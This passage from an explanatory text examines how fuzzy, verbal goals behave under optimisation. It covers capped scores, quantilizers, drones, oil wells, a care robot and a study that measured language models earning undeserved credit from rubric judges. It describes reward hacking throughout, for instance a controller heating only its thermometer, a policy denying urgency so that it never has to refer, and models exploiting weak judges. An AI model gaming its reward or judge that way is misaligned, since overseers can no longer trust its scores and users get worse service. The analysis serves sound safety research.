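The shape of the curve also matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one option gives $x=12$ for certain, and another gives an even chance of 10 or 110. The gamble averages 60, so a machine that maximises the average of $x$ takes it. A machine that maximises the average degree to which $x$ is "substantially larger than 10" takes the certain 12, because its degree is 0.80 and the gamble's average degree is 0.50.

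The curve now acts as what economists call a utility function, and its bends determine how much risk the machine takes. An engineer who only wanted a convenient formula for "substantially larger" has therefore also set how the machine handles risk, perhaps in an odd way. Close to 10, the curve bends the other way, so the machine chooses an even chance of 10 or 10.6 over a certain 10.3, although the two have the same average.

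Zadeh's squaring rule for "very" never reorders two days whose energy use is known, but it can reorder two gambles. Suppose one heating program uses 18 kWh every day, and another uses 10 or 28 kWh with equal probability:

| | 18 kWh for certain | 10 or 28 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Average use | 18 kWh | 19 kWh |
| Average degree of "little energy" | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| Average degree of "very little energy" | 0.36 | **0.505** |

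A household that asks for *very* little energy would get the program that uses more on average. Squaring the scores to represent "very" leaves the 10 kWh days at 1 but cuts the 18 kWh days from 0.60 to 0.36.

### Stopping at good enough

A curve with a flat top also changes what an optimiser chooses, even when there is only one goal and outcomes are certain. The curve for "comfortably warm", for example, is flat at its top from 20 to 23 °C. Within that range, the goal counts as fully met, so more warmth doesn't raise the score.

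An engineer can cap a numerical reward without using fuzzy sets, and a fuzzy goal such as "substantially larger than 10" may have no cap at all. Stating the goal in words still helps because "enough", "comfortably" and "little" remind the engineer to ask where the cap should go.

To see what a cap is worth, imagine that the gas company can choose between five ways of answering its customers. The judge's score is the proxy. The true value is how good the service really is, which the company can't see:

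| Plan | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 60 | 75 | 82 | 90 | 99 |
| True value | 58 | 73 | 80 | 70 | 20 |

Up to plan C, plans with higher scores also provide better service. Plan D devotes some of its effort to pleasing the judge, and plan E devotes nearly all of its effort to this. Maximising the score selects E, which is worth 20.

Now suppose the curve for "good service" reaches 1 at a score of 75. Plans B, C, D and E tie, and a random choice among them is worth 60.75 on average. That is three times as good as maximising, but it is still worse than any of B, C or D, and one time in four it produces E. The result also depends on where the company puts the cap:

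| Score that counts as fully good | Plans that tie | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, C, D, E | 60.20 |
| 75 | B, C, D, E | 60.75 |
| 82 | C, D, E | 56.67 |
| 90 | D, E | 45.00 |
| 99 | E | 20.00 |

A company that sees only the scores might well choose 90 because it sounds like a higher standard. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point more optimisation starts to do harm. If they are right, choosing the cap is partly guesswork, and in this example a low guess does much less harm than a high one.

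### What happens to ties

Few machines break ties at random. A programmer who dislikes ties may add a rule that picks the higher raw score, which brings back plan E. A bonus of a thousandth of a point for each extra mark from the judge has the same effect, because it is the only difference left among the tied plans. Picking the tied plan that takes the least work may also lead to E, since an answer that only has to look good is often easier to produce than one that is good.

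When every answer in a group gets full marks, training doesn't change the policy, so the habits it had before training determine which acceptable answer it gives. This is probably safer than a random choice, as long as those habits are good. But when the judge accepts some answers in a group and rejects others, training raises the probability of every accepted answer, including any accepted by mistake.

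Ties also matter in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical account of plan E. Their agent knows how its environment works and picks whatever policy has the highest expected score on a fixed proxy. The proxy depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about. Their baseline is the best policy anyone could choose while knowing nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. Their example is a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies on the floor, useless but harmless.

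Under their conditions, an agent that optimises almost any such proxy well enough does worse than the robot on the floor. The designer could prevent this only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But an agent with the right limit on its capability produces valuable outcomes.

The heating instruction contains 416 bits of information, counting eight bits for each of its 52 characters, and the two curves add six numbers. A language model that judges by the wording adds far more, because it learned from a vast amount of text about what people like and dislike. Nobody has worked out whether that would be enough, and the theorem doesn't give a figure for any real system.

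Marklund and colleagues allow ties, so their result can still apply when the proxy is capped. When several policies tie, their agent chooses between them by where their outcomes fall on a fixed list. A tie-breaking rule that favoured familiar ways of acting would be a different model, possibly a safer one.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, proposed replacing the maximiser with a *quantilizer*, a design built around familiar behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the proposal with the example of a machine that is told to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash in the process.

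A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which says how likely each action would be if somebody trustworthy were acting normally. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and draws one of those actions at random in proportion to its base probability. Suppose the gas company's staff would follow plans A to E with probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01. With $q=0.5$, the quantilizer keeps all of E, D and C, which add up to 0.40, and 0.10 of B:

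$$
\frac{0.01\times20+0.14\times70+0.25\times80+0.10\times73}{0.5}=74.6
$$

| Fraction kept, $q$ | Average true value | Chance of plan E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate the staff) | 69.3 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 74.6 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 72.0 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 65.0 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 20.0 | 100% |

Some selection improves on what the staff would do, but too much leads back to plan E. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so replacing one always-rising curve with another doesn't change the result here either.

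No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If $c(x)\ge 0$ is any harm that action $x$ might do, it follows that

$$
\text{expected harm from the quantilizer}\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\times\text{expected harm from the base distribution}
$$

This holds for harms nobody thought of, which makes the idea attractive. The company doesn't have to know that plan E is bad, as long as its staff rarely follow it.

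The same base distribution also improves the capped goal. If the company follows its staff's habits among the plans that score at least 75, the average true value is 74.1 instead of 60.75, and the chance of E falls from 25 per cent to 1.4 per cent. In this example, the rule for choosing among tied plans matters more than the exact position of the cap.

But the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. For a task that no person has done, there may be no trustworthy behaviour to start from. A very rare disaster may also be so bad that doubling its probability is unacceptable. The factor grows if the quantilizer chooses each step separately and a harm needs several unusual steps in a row. If $q=0.5$ and the probability of each bad step doubles, a disaster that takes ten such steps becomes 1,024 times as likely. The company could instead apply the quantilizer to whole sequences of steps,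 but it would then need a base distribution over them.

### A pass mark for every requirement

A cap can also stop a surplus on one requirement from offsetting a failure on another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) build a theory of alignment around this idea in *Alignment via Generalization*. They replace the single objective with a large collection of specific requirements, each with its own measure of loss, range of situations and acceptable-loss threshold, $\tau$. They aim to minimise the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement.

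They illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Suppose model A is slightly better than model B at predicting how drivers position themselves on wide, empty roads, but worse at predicting what they do when a hazard appears. Hazards are so rare that model A can have the better average, even though it is far more dangerous. If each situation has its own threshold instead, both models pass the one for ordinary roads, where A's extra accuracy doesn't improve its score, but only B passes the one for hazards.

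The pass-or-fail version isn't fuzzy, since the degree jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also use a gradual version that penalises a loss $u$ by $\max(0,\,u-\tau)^2$. Subtracting this penalty from 1 gives a curve much like the one for "little energy", which stays at 1 up to a limit and then falls.

Thresholds don't remove compensation entirely. With 100 equally likely requirements, a car that hits pedestrians but passes everything else violates 1 per cent of them, so it scores better than a car that brakes and corners slightly too sharply, which violates 2 per cent. To prevent this, someone has to give the pedestrian requirement more weight, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that the choice of probabilities determines how important each requirement is.

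Pass marks are also awkward to train on because, as with a judge's yes-or-no verdicts, a small improvement earns nothing unless it crosses the threshold. The proposed solution is to train a model on a weighted average of the requirements, test it on fresh examples of each one, raise the weights of the requirements it handles badly, and repeat. This produces a set of models, and the system picks one at random for each use. The guarantee covers the average over the set, so an individual model may still fail some requirement.

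That guarantee assumes that a single model could meet every requirement with room to spare, and that training comes close to the best possible model every time. Even then, with 100 requirements, 95 per cent confidence and a net margin of 0.1 on a loss scale from 0 to 1, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds, each with its own training run. Nobody would train a large language model that many times, though fewer rounds may be enough in practice. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open how to choose requirements that represent what people want, and note that many near-duplicates may still leave out something important.

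### Heating only the thermometer

Suppose the heating controller finds that it can direct a little warm air at the thermometer. The thermometer reads 21 °C and the heater uses 5 kWh that day, but the rest of the room stays at 14 °C.

The reading is comfortably warm to degree 1, and 5 kWh is little energy to degree 1, so the minimum, the product, the Łukasiewicz rule and the mean all give a score of 1. The best of the three honest settings for a winter day scored 0.67 under the minimum and 0.80 under the mean, and the trick scores higher than the honest settings under every rule. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares many versions of "and", but a cleverer formula won't help, because they all obey the condition $T(1,a)=a$ and so combine 1 and 1 into 1.

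Saturation doesn't help either. It removes the reward for excess, but a reading of 21 °C isn't excessive and falls well inside the flat part of the curve. Surveying residents about what "comfortably warm" means to them would make the curve more accurate but wouldn't prevent the trick, because they would be describing the air in the room, while the controller would still apply their curve to the reading.

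An acceptable-loss threshold rules out heating the thermometer instead of the room only if some requirement uses other evidence, such as a second thermometer by the sofa or a count of how often people complain. If a hundred requirements all used the first thermometer, they would all be met. A quantilizer does better, provided the people whose behaviour it is based on hardly ever heat just the thermometer. If they do it on one day in a thousand, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ does it on at most one day in a hundred.

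### What each "and" teaches

So far the optimiser has chosen the highest-scoring option from a given set. A neural network in training usually works towards a high score in small steps. It follows the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when each number used to compute it rises slightly. Two rules for "and" may agree on the best possible answer and still have very different gradients on the way to it.

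Van Krieken and colleagues worked out these gradients for neural networks that learn from logical rules. Suppose an answer to a gas customer puts the urgent advice first to degree 0.2, is clear to degree 0.6 and is honest to degree 0.9. The table shows how fast the score rises with each degree:

| Rule | Score | Urgent first (0.2) | Clear (0.6) | Honest (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
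| Product | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mean | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean with squared shortfalls | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

When "and" is computed as the minimum, training corrects only the goal with the lowest score. This is reasonable for three goals but risky when "and" covers many cases, as in "put the urgent advice first in *every* reply". Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of learning that all ravens are black from pictures that include a raven covered in red paint. If the network correctly reports that this raven is red, its entire correction comes from that one picture. In the gas company's data, the equivalent is one message that somebody labelled urgent by mistake.

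The minimum can also leave training stuck. Suppose a reply must *refer the customer or solve the problem, and, if it refers the customer, explain why*, and it currently refers to degree 0.4, solves to degree 0.2 and explains to degree 0.1. With the maximum for "or", the first half of the goal scores lower, so training raises the referral. Once the referral passes 0.5, the second half scores lower, so training reduces the referral again. The referral stays near 0.5, and solving and explaining never improve. On a formula of this form, van Krieken and colleagues reached the best answer from only 88.8 per cent of random starting points.

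The Łukasiewicz rule goes flat. For $n$ goals, it gives a gradient only when the average degree is above $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.5 for two goals and 0.9 for ten. If all combinations of degrees were equally likely, that would happen for $1/n!$ of them:

| Number of goals | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with any gradient | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/120 | 1/3,628,800 |

Real policies don't produce all combinations equally often, and a good one may spend most of its time where the rule works. An untrained policy probably won't, so it would have no way to start improving.

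The product has a milder version of the same fault. The gradient for each goal's degree is the product of all the other degrees, so it becomes tiny when several goals are poorly met, which is when a policy has most to learn. Taking the logarithm of the product fixes this, because the gradient for a degree $a$ becomes $1/a$ whatever the others are. The logarithm is an increasing function, so by the argument about order it changes how training reaches the best answer but not which answer is best.

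The gas company's algorithm compares the rewards of complete answers instead of calculating these gradients, but flat regions still hinder its learning. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, for example, a group of mediocre answers all earn 0, so the policy learns nothing from them. A flat region below the goal prevents learning just as a flat top prevents overshooting, so a designer who wants to cap a goal should keep the reward sloping upward below the cap.

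Van Krieken and colleagues found in experiments that networks learned best with combinations of operators that did not obey the usual laws of logic. A designer may therefore have to choose between a formula that fits the meaning of "and" and one that a network can learn from. The experiments trained networks with few labels, not policies pursuing goals, so the best combination for a policy may be different.

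### "If urgent, then refer"

Many verbal goals are conditional. The gas company might say that *if a message is urgent, the reply must refer the customer to the emergency line*. Such a rule is true whenever the "if" part is false, so any reply to a routine billing question satisfies it. Logicians call this vacuous truth. It is harmless unless the system that has to follow the rule also decides which messages are urgent.

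Suppose one network estimates how urgent a message is, $a$, and how strongly to refer the customer, $c$. For a message with $a=0.6$ and $c=0.2$, training can make the rule truer by raising the referral or by lowering the urgency. Four standard formulas for "if" reward these changes at different rates:

| Formula for "if $a$, then $c$" | Truth of the rule | Gain from referring more | Gain from denying urgency |
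|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach: $1-a+ac$ | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Kleene–Dienes: $\max(1-a,\,c)$ | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz: $\min(1,\,1-a+c)$ | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Gödel: 1 if $a\le c$, otherwise $c$ | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |

Under the first two, training on this message mostly or entirely teaches the network to call such messages less urgent. A network that learns to rate every message as routine satisfies the rule perfectly without ever referring anyone.

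Van Krieken and colleagues describe the same choice for a network that labels a bird as a raven that isn't black. Training can change the label to a black raven or to something other than a raven. They argue that the second correction is usually better, because the world contains far more non-black things that aren't ravens than ravens. This reasoning suits a network that describes pictures, but it doesn't suit a goal, where the company wants the reply to change and the facts about the customer to stay as they are. They find that the Gödel formula performs poorly because it never corrects the "if" part, which is the property the gas company needs. But the formula would also push the network to refer a customer whose message is urgent only to degree 0.1.

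The raven example shows a further problem with counting. Suppose one service referred 1,000 urgent callers and failed to refer one, while another answered 1,000 routine questions and failed to refer its only urgent caller. Both followed the rule in 1,000 of 1,001 cases, so they get the same score, although the second has never referred anyone who needed it.

The company can fix much of this by having someone else label the urgent messages before training, then scoring the policy only on those messages. The first service would then score 0.999 and the second 0, and the policy would gain nothing by denying that a message is urgent. But fixed labels protect the "if" part only where the policy can't change the facts. An adviser that never asks a follow-up question will be told about fewer gas leaks. A controller told to keep the living room warm *if anyone is in it* could let the room get so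 cold that everybody leaves, and an accurate sensor would then show that the room was empty.

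## Fuzzy goals in robots and ethical rule bases

The heating controller and the gas company's adviser are invented, but engineers have built systems whose instructions contain words like "far", "high" and "severe". Most published tests of these systems measure performance. To detect gaming, a tester also needs a measure of success that the system isn't trained to raise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. It describes, for example, a drone that earns a reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

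### A drone that should slow down near the gate

Şahin, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuzzy Logic Theory-based Adaptive Reward Shaping for Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARS)*, trained a simulated drone to fly through a zigzag of gates and hover at the end. It earned a bonus for each gate, smaller rewards for lining up with the gate and hovering in the right place, and a large penalty for a collision. In the ordinary version, the reward that guided it between gates depended on changes in the distance to the next gate. In FARS, this reward came from rules stated in words: flying fast is good when the gate is far away, and flying slowly is good when it is near.

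FARS turns these rules into a number in two ways, named after the engineers Ebrahim Mamdani and Michio Sugeno. Suppose the rule is *if the drone is far and fast, the reward is large*, and the drone is far to degree 0.8 and fast to degree 0.6. Here "and" means taking the smaller of the two degrees, so the rule applies to degree 0.6.

In Mamdani inference, "large" is a fuzzy set of rewards. Suppose membership in this set rises in a straight line from 0 at a reward of 0.5 to 1 at a reward of 1. A rule that applies to degree 0.6 cuts the curve off at that height, and the centre of gravity of the area under the cut curve gives a reward of 0.81. In Sugeno inference, "large" can simply be a number, such as 0.9, and 0.6 is the weight that number gets in the average when other rules also apply.

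Now add a rule that makes the reward small when the drone is *near* and fast. If the drone is near to degree 0.2, this rule applies to degree 0.2. With 0.1 as the number for "small", Sugeno inference gives the weighted average

$$
\frac{0.6\times0.9+0.2\times0.1}{0.6+0.2}=0.70
$$

Mamdani inference gives 0.64 if the curve for "small" mirrors the one for "large". An engineer who forgot the second rule would leave a loophole. Under Sugeno inference, a drone speeding towards a gate that is far only to degree 0.1 would still earn 0.9, because no other rule would lower the average.

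Şahin and colleagues trained each version from five random starting points on each of three courses, and tested every trained policy 5,000 times. On the easy course, all three versions passed the final gate more than 95 per cent of the time on average. On the medium course, all three exceeded 90 per cent, with the ordinary reward slightly ahead. The hard course had gates turned by up to 60 degrees, with only about six centimetres to spare on each side of the drone. On this course, the fuzzy versions settled down after about 100 rounds of training instead of 150. The Mamdani version had the highest average success rate, above 90 per cent, and varied least between runs. The ordinary reward reached 95 per cent in some runs but was much less consistent. Şahin and colleagues put the improvement at about 5 per cent at most, which is small given that each version had only five runs.

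The change of guide also removed a safeguard. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) cites a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues about guides of the form

$$
F=\gamma\phi(s')-\phi(s)
$$

where $\phi$ scores a situation, $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after a move, and $\gamma$ slightly discounts later rewards. Such a guide leaves the best policy unchanged, because whatever the drone gains by approaching a gate it loses again by retreating. The ordinary guide has this form. The fuzzy one pays the drone for being near and slow at every moment, so a drone that hovered in front of a gate could collect the reward until its 15 seconds ran out. Whether that would earn more than racing depends on the size of the other rewards.

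Şahin and colleagues anticipated a related problem. At similar speeds, their rules give more reward for being closer to the gate, so that the drone doesn't slow down early and stay back. They report no exploits. They also counted the gates passed separately from the total reward, so a drone that hovered instead of racing would have done badly in their tests, though one that lingered briefly before each gate might not have.

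The words here describe a style of flying, while the goal of passing the gates is still a numerical bonus. This is typical, as *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) finds that most work combining fuzzy systems with reinforcement learning uses the fuzzy systems for auxiliary modelling or outside guidance.

### "Always stay clear, eventually arrive"

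Many instructions concern a whole journey, so a separate score for each moment can't express them. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on measurements that change over time. A run gets a positive score if it satisfies the requirement and a negative score if it doesn't, and the size of the score shows by how much.

Suppose a robot must *always stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle and eventually come within 0.5 m of its target*. Here is one run of five steps, with distances in metres:

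| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Margin for "clear" | 1.6 | 0.7 | **0.2** | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Distance to target | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Margin for "arrived" | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | **0.4** |

"Always" takes the smallest margin, since one collision is enough to fail. "Eventually" takes the largest, since arriving once is enough to succeed. "And" takes the minimum of the two, as in Bellman and Zadeh's rule:

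$$
\rho=\min(0.2,\ 0.4)=0.2
$$

The robot could have passed 20 cm closer to the obstacle before breaking the requirement.

This score measures the distance from a sharp boundary, set at 0.5 m for "clear", so it isn't a degree of membership. It also keeps rising after the robot has met the requirement. Passing 20 cm further from the obstacle would double the score, although the original run was already acceptable.

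Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, note that earlier work maximises either the probability of satisfying the formula or the average score. These aims can conflict. A route with an even chance of scoring 0.5 or −0.2 has a higher average (0.15) than a route that always scores 0.1, but it breaks the requirement half the time, when its score is negative.

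Training on the temporal-logic score is difficult because it is usually known only at the end of a run. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) therefore assigns a time to each part of the formula. "Reach A and reach B within 160 steps" might become "reach A at step 35 and B at step 120". The policy then receives rewards for approaching and completing each subgoal, and penalties for breaking a standing constraint such as avoiding an obstacle. The temporal-logic score counts towards the reward only at the last step. A second network learns to predict which sets of times will work.

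In five simulated environments, which included a drone and a four-legged robot, this method improved the success rate by an average of 31.6 per cent over the best competing method. But Meng and colleagues count a run as successful if it satisfies the formula, so the result shows that the policy can satisfy a formula but doesn't test whether the formula captures what anybody wants. The success rate could have been just as high if an engineer had set the distance for "clear" dangerously low.

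Gómez Ruiz and colleagues come closer to an independent check. They use short formulas to trigger rewards and separate "evaluation formulas" to assess complete runs, because a long formula's score is not very informative partway through a run. After step 2 in the table, for instance, the final score can't exceed 0.2, but nobody knows yet whether the robot will arrive. The separation could also expose gaming if the evaluation formula covered something the rewards left out, such as the robot's energy use.

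### Steering an oil well towards "high"

The drone's rules came from common sense about flying. Rajati wanted a procedure for cases where even experts don't know which rules would achieve the goal. His example is an oil well where the goal is for production to be *high*. Operators inject steam into the well to make the oil flow, then control the flow with a valve called a choke, largely by rules of thumb.

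A program first extracts descriptive rules from past records, such as *if pressure is low, the temperature drop is high, the cycle is near its end and the choke is high, then production is medium*. It groups the rules by their outcome and compares neighbouring groups. If, under otherwise identical conditions, production was low when the choke was low and medium when the choke was high, the program turns this pair into the instruction *under those conditions, if the choke is low, change it by the difference between "high" and "low"*. Comparing the medium and high groups gives similar instructions for raising production from medium to high. Once production is high, other rules leave the choke unchanged, so the goal has a built-in stopping point.

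Exact matches were scarce, so Rajati also compared rules with similar conditions and weighted the resulting instruction by how much the fuzzy sets overlapped. This produced between 2,798 and 7,201 instructions for each of nine wells. Where several instructions differed only in weight, he kept the one with the highest, which left between 71 and 243 per well. Every three hours, Mamdani inference combined the remaining instructions into a choke adjustment of at most a tenth of the choke's full range.

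Rajati tested the instructions on neural networks that he had trained to imitate the wells. He reported production gains of 10.1 to 20.2 per cent, with an average of 15.6 per cent. However, these figures compare the network's production under the new instructions with the real well's production under its operators, so any overestimate by the network counts as an improvement. During training, the network predicted each reading from real earlier readings, but in the test it used its own predictions for a whole cycle, so errors could accumulate. Running the operators' choke settings through the same network would have been a fairer comparison.

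*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking that exploits a flawed reward from reward hacking that exploits a flawed environment, such as a bug in a simulator. Rajati's procedure is less prone to the second kind than a trained policy would be, because the program derived its instructions from records and didn't adjust them to raise the network's output. The goal is more of a concern because "high production" leaves out steam. Operators adjust the choke partly to avoid blowing off expensive steam, but the test results include no figure for steam lost.

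The comparisons can also make a coincidence look like a cause. If operators tended to open the choke when a well's flow was already strong for some unrecorded reason, the program would wrongly attribute the flow to the choke. Rajati suggests applying the method to financial, biomedical and social systems, where unrecorded causes are probably more common. He leaves systems with several controls and outputs to future work, so the procedure can't yet handle a goal such as "high production and little wasted steam".

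### Judging a damaged screw

*Applying Answer Set Programming with Fuzzy Membership Functions* (Ferragina, Galati and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs of screws rather than instrument readings such as distance, speed or pressure. A neural network highlights possible damage, and a clustering program learns membership curves from the images for words such as "small" for the damaged area and "high" for its colour intensity. Hand-written rules then decide whether to discard, repair or discount the screw.

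In one example, the rules imply that a screw has a functional defect to degree 0.909, but they support "high severity" only to degree 0.020. The program also requires the degrees for different severity words to be consistent, and on its curves, damage that is highly severe to degree 0.020 is at least moderately severe to degree 0.892. The discard rule takes the minimum of 0.909 and 0.892, which is above the cutoff of 0.5, so the screw is discarded.

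Ferragina and colleagues acknowledge that the product or the Łukasiewicz rule would have prevented this decision. With the product, the degree of high severity falls from 0.020 to about 0.0015, and the degree of "at least medium", calculated from the same curves, is then roughly 0.37, below the cutoff. The decision about a visibly defective screw therefore depends on a difference that no inspector could be expected to judge.

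The system shows that fuzzy rules can use features of an image if another model extracts them. The words in the rules still refer to a short list of features, including area, shape and colour. Ferragina and colleagues give only two worked examples, both of screws, and nothing in the system learns to raise a score, so the work provides no evidence about gaming.

### A patient refuses her medicine

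Ethical words are harder to connect to measurements. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, of risk-based ethical decisions, consider a care robot whose competent adult patient refuses her medicine. The robot can accept her decision, try again later or try again now. It receives two ratings from 0 to 10, one for the severity of her illness and one for her mental condition. Fuzzy rules turn these ratings into a risk of physical harm, and further rules turn the risk into an action:

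| Severity of illness | Mental condition good | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Medium | Accept | Try later | Try now |
| High | Try later | Try now | Try now |

Each rule also has a certainty factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly its writers believe it.

To check the rules formally, Dyoub and Lisi convert them into a Petri net, a diagram with a circle for each statement, a bar for each rule and arrows between them. A program can then trace the routes through the diagram to look for rules that lead nowhere, contradict one another, form loops or repeat one another. It found no such errors. This check covers only the structure of the rules, so it can't show whether their writers left out something important.

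Validation compares the rules with a reference model that draws on a domain expert. This showed that the robot's rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. The robot also had no rule to try again later when the immediate risk was low but those consequences were medium or high. Dyoub and Lisi added both, then ran two numerical tests.

In the first test, the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the mental condition bad to degree 0.8. The expert expects "high risk" to exceed 0.7. The method takes the minimum and multiplies it by the rule's certainty of 0.9, which gives 0.72, so the model passes. In the other test, the illness is of medium severity to degree 0.9, the mental condition good to degree 0.8 and the long-term consequences medium to degree 0.8. "Try again later" should exceed 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi calculate 0.64 and conclude that the model contains errors. Their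 own formula actually gives 0.512, because the certainty of the second rule in the chain should also count:

$$
\min(0.9,\,0.8)\times0.8=0.64,\qquad \min(0.64,\,0.8)\times0.8=0.512
$$

The model fails either way, but the test may be at fault. Even if the patient fitted every description to degree 1, two rules with a certainty of 0.8 could give at most $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, which is below the 0.7 that the test requires. The reference model uses the same two certainties, so it would fail its own test. The expert's confidence in the rules and expectation about the result can't both be right. The final number also mixes how well the words fit the patient with how much the expert trusts the rules, so it isn't clear what exceeding 0.7 would mean.

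A more basic omission, which none of the checks detects, is the patient's autonomy. The dilemma arises because she has a right to refuse, but the case study scores only the risk of physical harm. Respect for her autonomy has no degree and no rule of its own. The rules also don't limit how often the robot may ask. If her illness is severe and her mental condition average, they require the robot to try again now, and again after her next refusal. The formal check for circular rules doesn't detect this loop because it is in the robot's behaviour, not its reasoning.

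Dyoub and Lisi implemented only the risk calculation in software, and people wrote all the rules by hand. They were not training a policy, so gaming could not arise. It could arise if someone later trained a robot to keep its patients' calculated risk low and let it supply the two ratings. The robot could learn to rate a seriously ill patient as mildly ill, and under the rules it would then accept her refusal.

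## How trained models meet the wording and miss the meaning

The care robot's gaming was hypothetical, but researchers have now measured gaming in language models trained on rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models at the data company Scale AI and tracked how much of the rising reward the answers deserved on each criterion.

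### One judge in training, three in the check

The four main runs each trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open language model. Two runs used about 12,500 medical questions, and two used about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, OpenAI's cheap GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. The training settings were otherwise identical.

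A panel of three more capable models from rival companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the answers again. The panel had no influence on training. It received the same questions, answers, rubrics and instructions as the training judge, so any difference in the marks comes from how the models applied the criteria.

To isolate what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They compared versions of the policy 25 training steps apart, on 300 test questions per subject, and calculated

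$$
\text{exploitation rate}(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}
$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test question, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at step $t$ but did not 25 steps earlier. $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the gas company's policy newly earns credit on criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30 per cent. A credit that any panel member accepts doesn't count as exploitation, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

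| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

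By the end of the weak-judge runs, about two thirds of the new credit in medicine and three quarters in science was for criteria that no panel member thought the answer had met. The score the weak judge gave kept rising almost to the last step. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, so the policy did improve for the first half of training.

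An exploitation rate can rise simply because genuine improvements run out and undeserved credits make up a larger share of what remains. That probably explains part of the rise here, but Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of undeserved credits grew too. When they repeated the medical run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the answers were better, but the exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

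HealthBench, the public test of medical advice, is a partly independent check because a different model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers. The weak-judge policy rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25 per cent of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19 per cent. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

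The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all five models' judgements with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using F1 averaged over passes and fails, on a scale to 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The strong judge therefore seems about as good as the models that checked it, and some of the credits they rejected may have been deserved. The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5, and the fall on HealthBench is further evidence against it. Each configuration had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the training results would vary with another random start.

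### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from both sides and wrote one sentence on why each judgement had failed, leaving out the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three main groups. The examples in this table are invented for the gas company:

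| Failure | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells the customer to leave the house and phone the emergency line | Only tells the customer to phone |
| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the customer must not touch the light switches | Says not to touch them, without a reason |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | States that carbon monoxide has no smell | States that carbon monoxide is dangerous |

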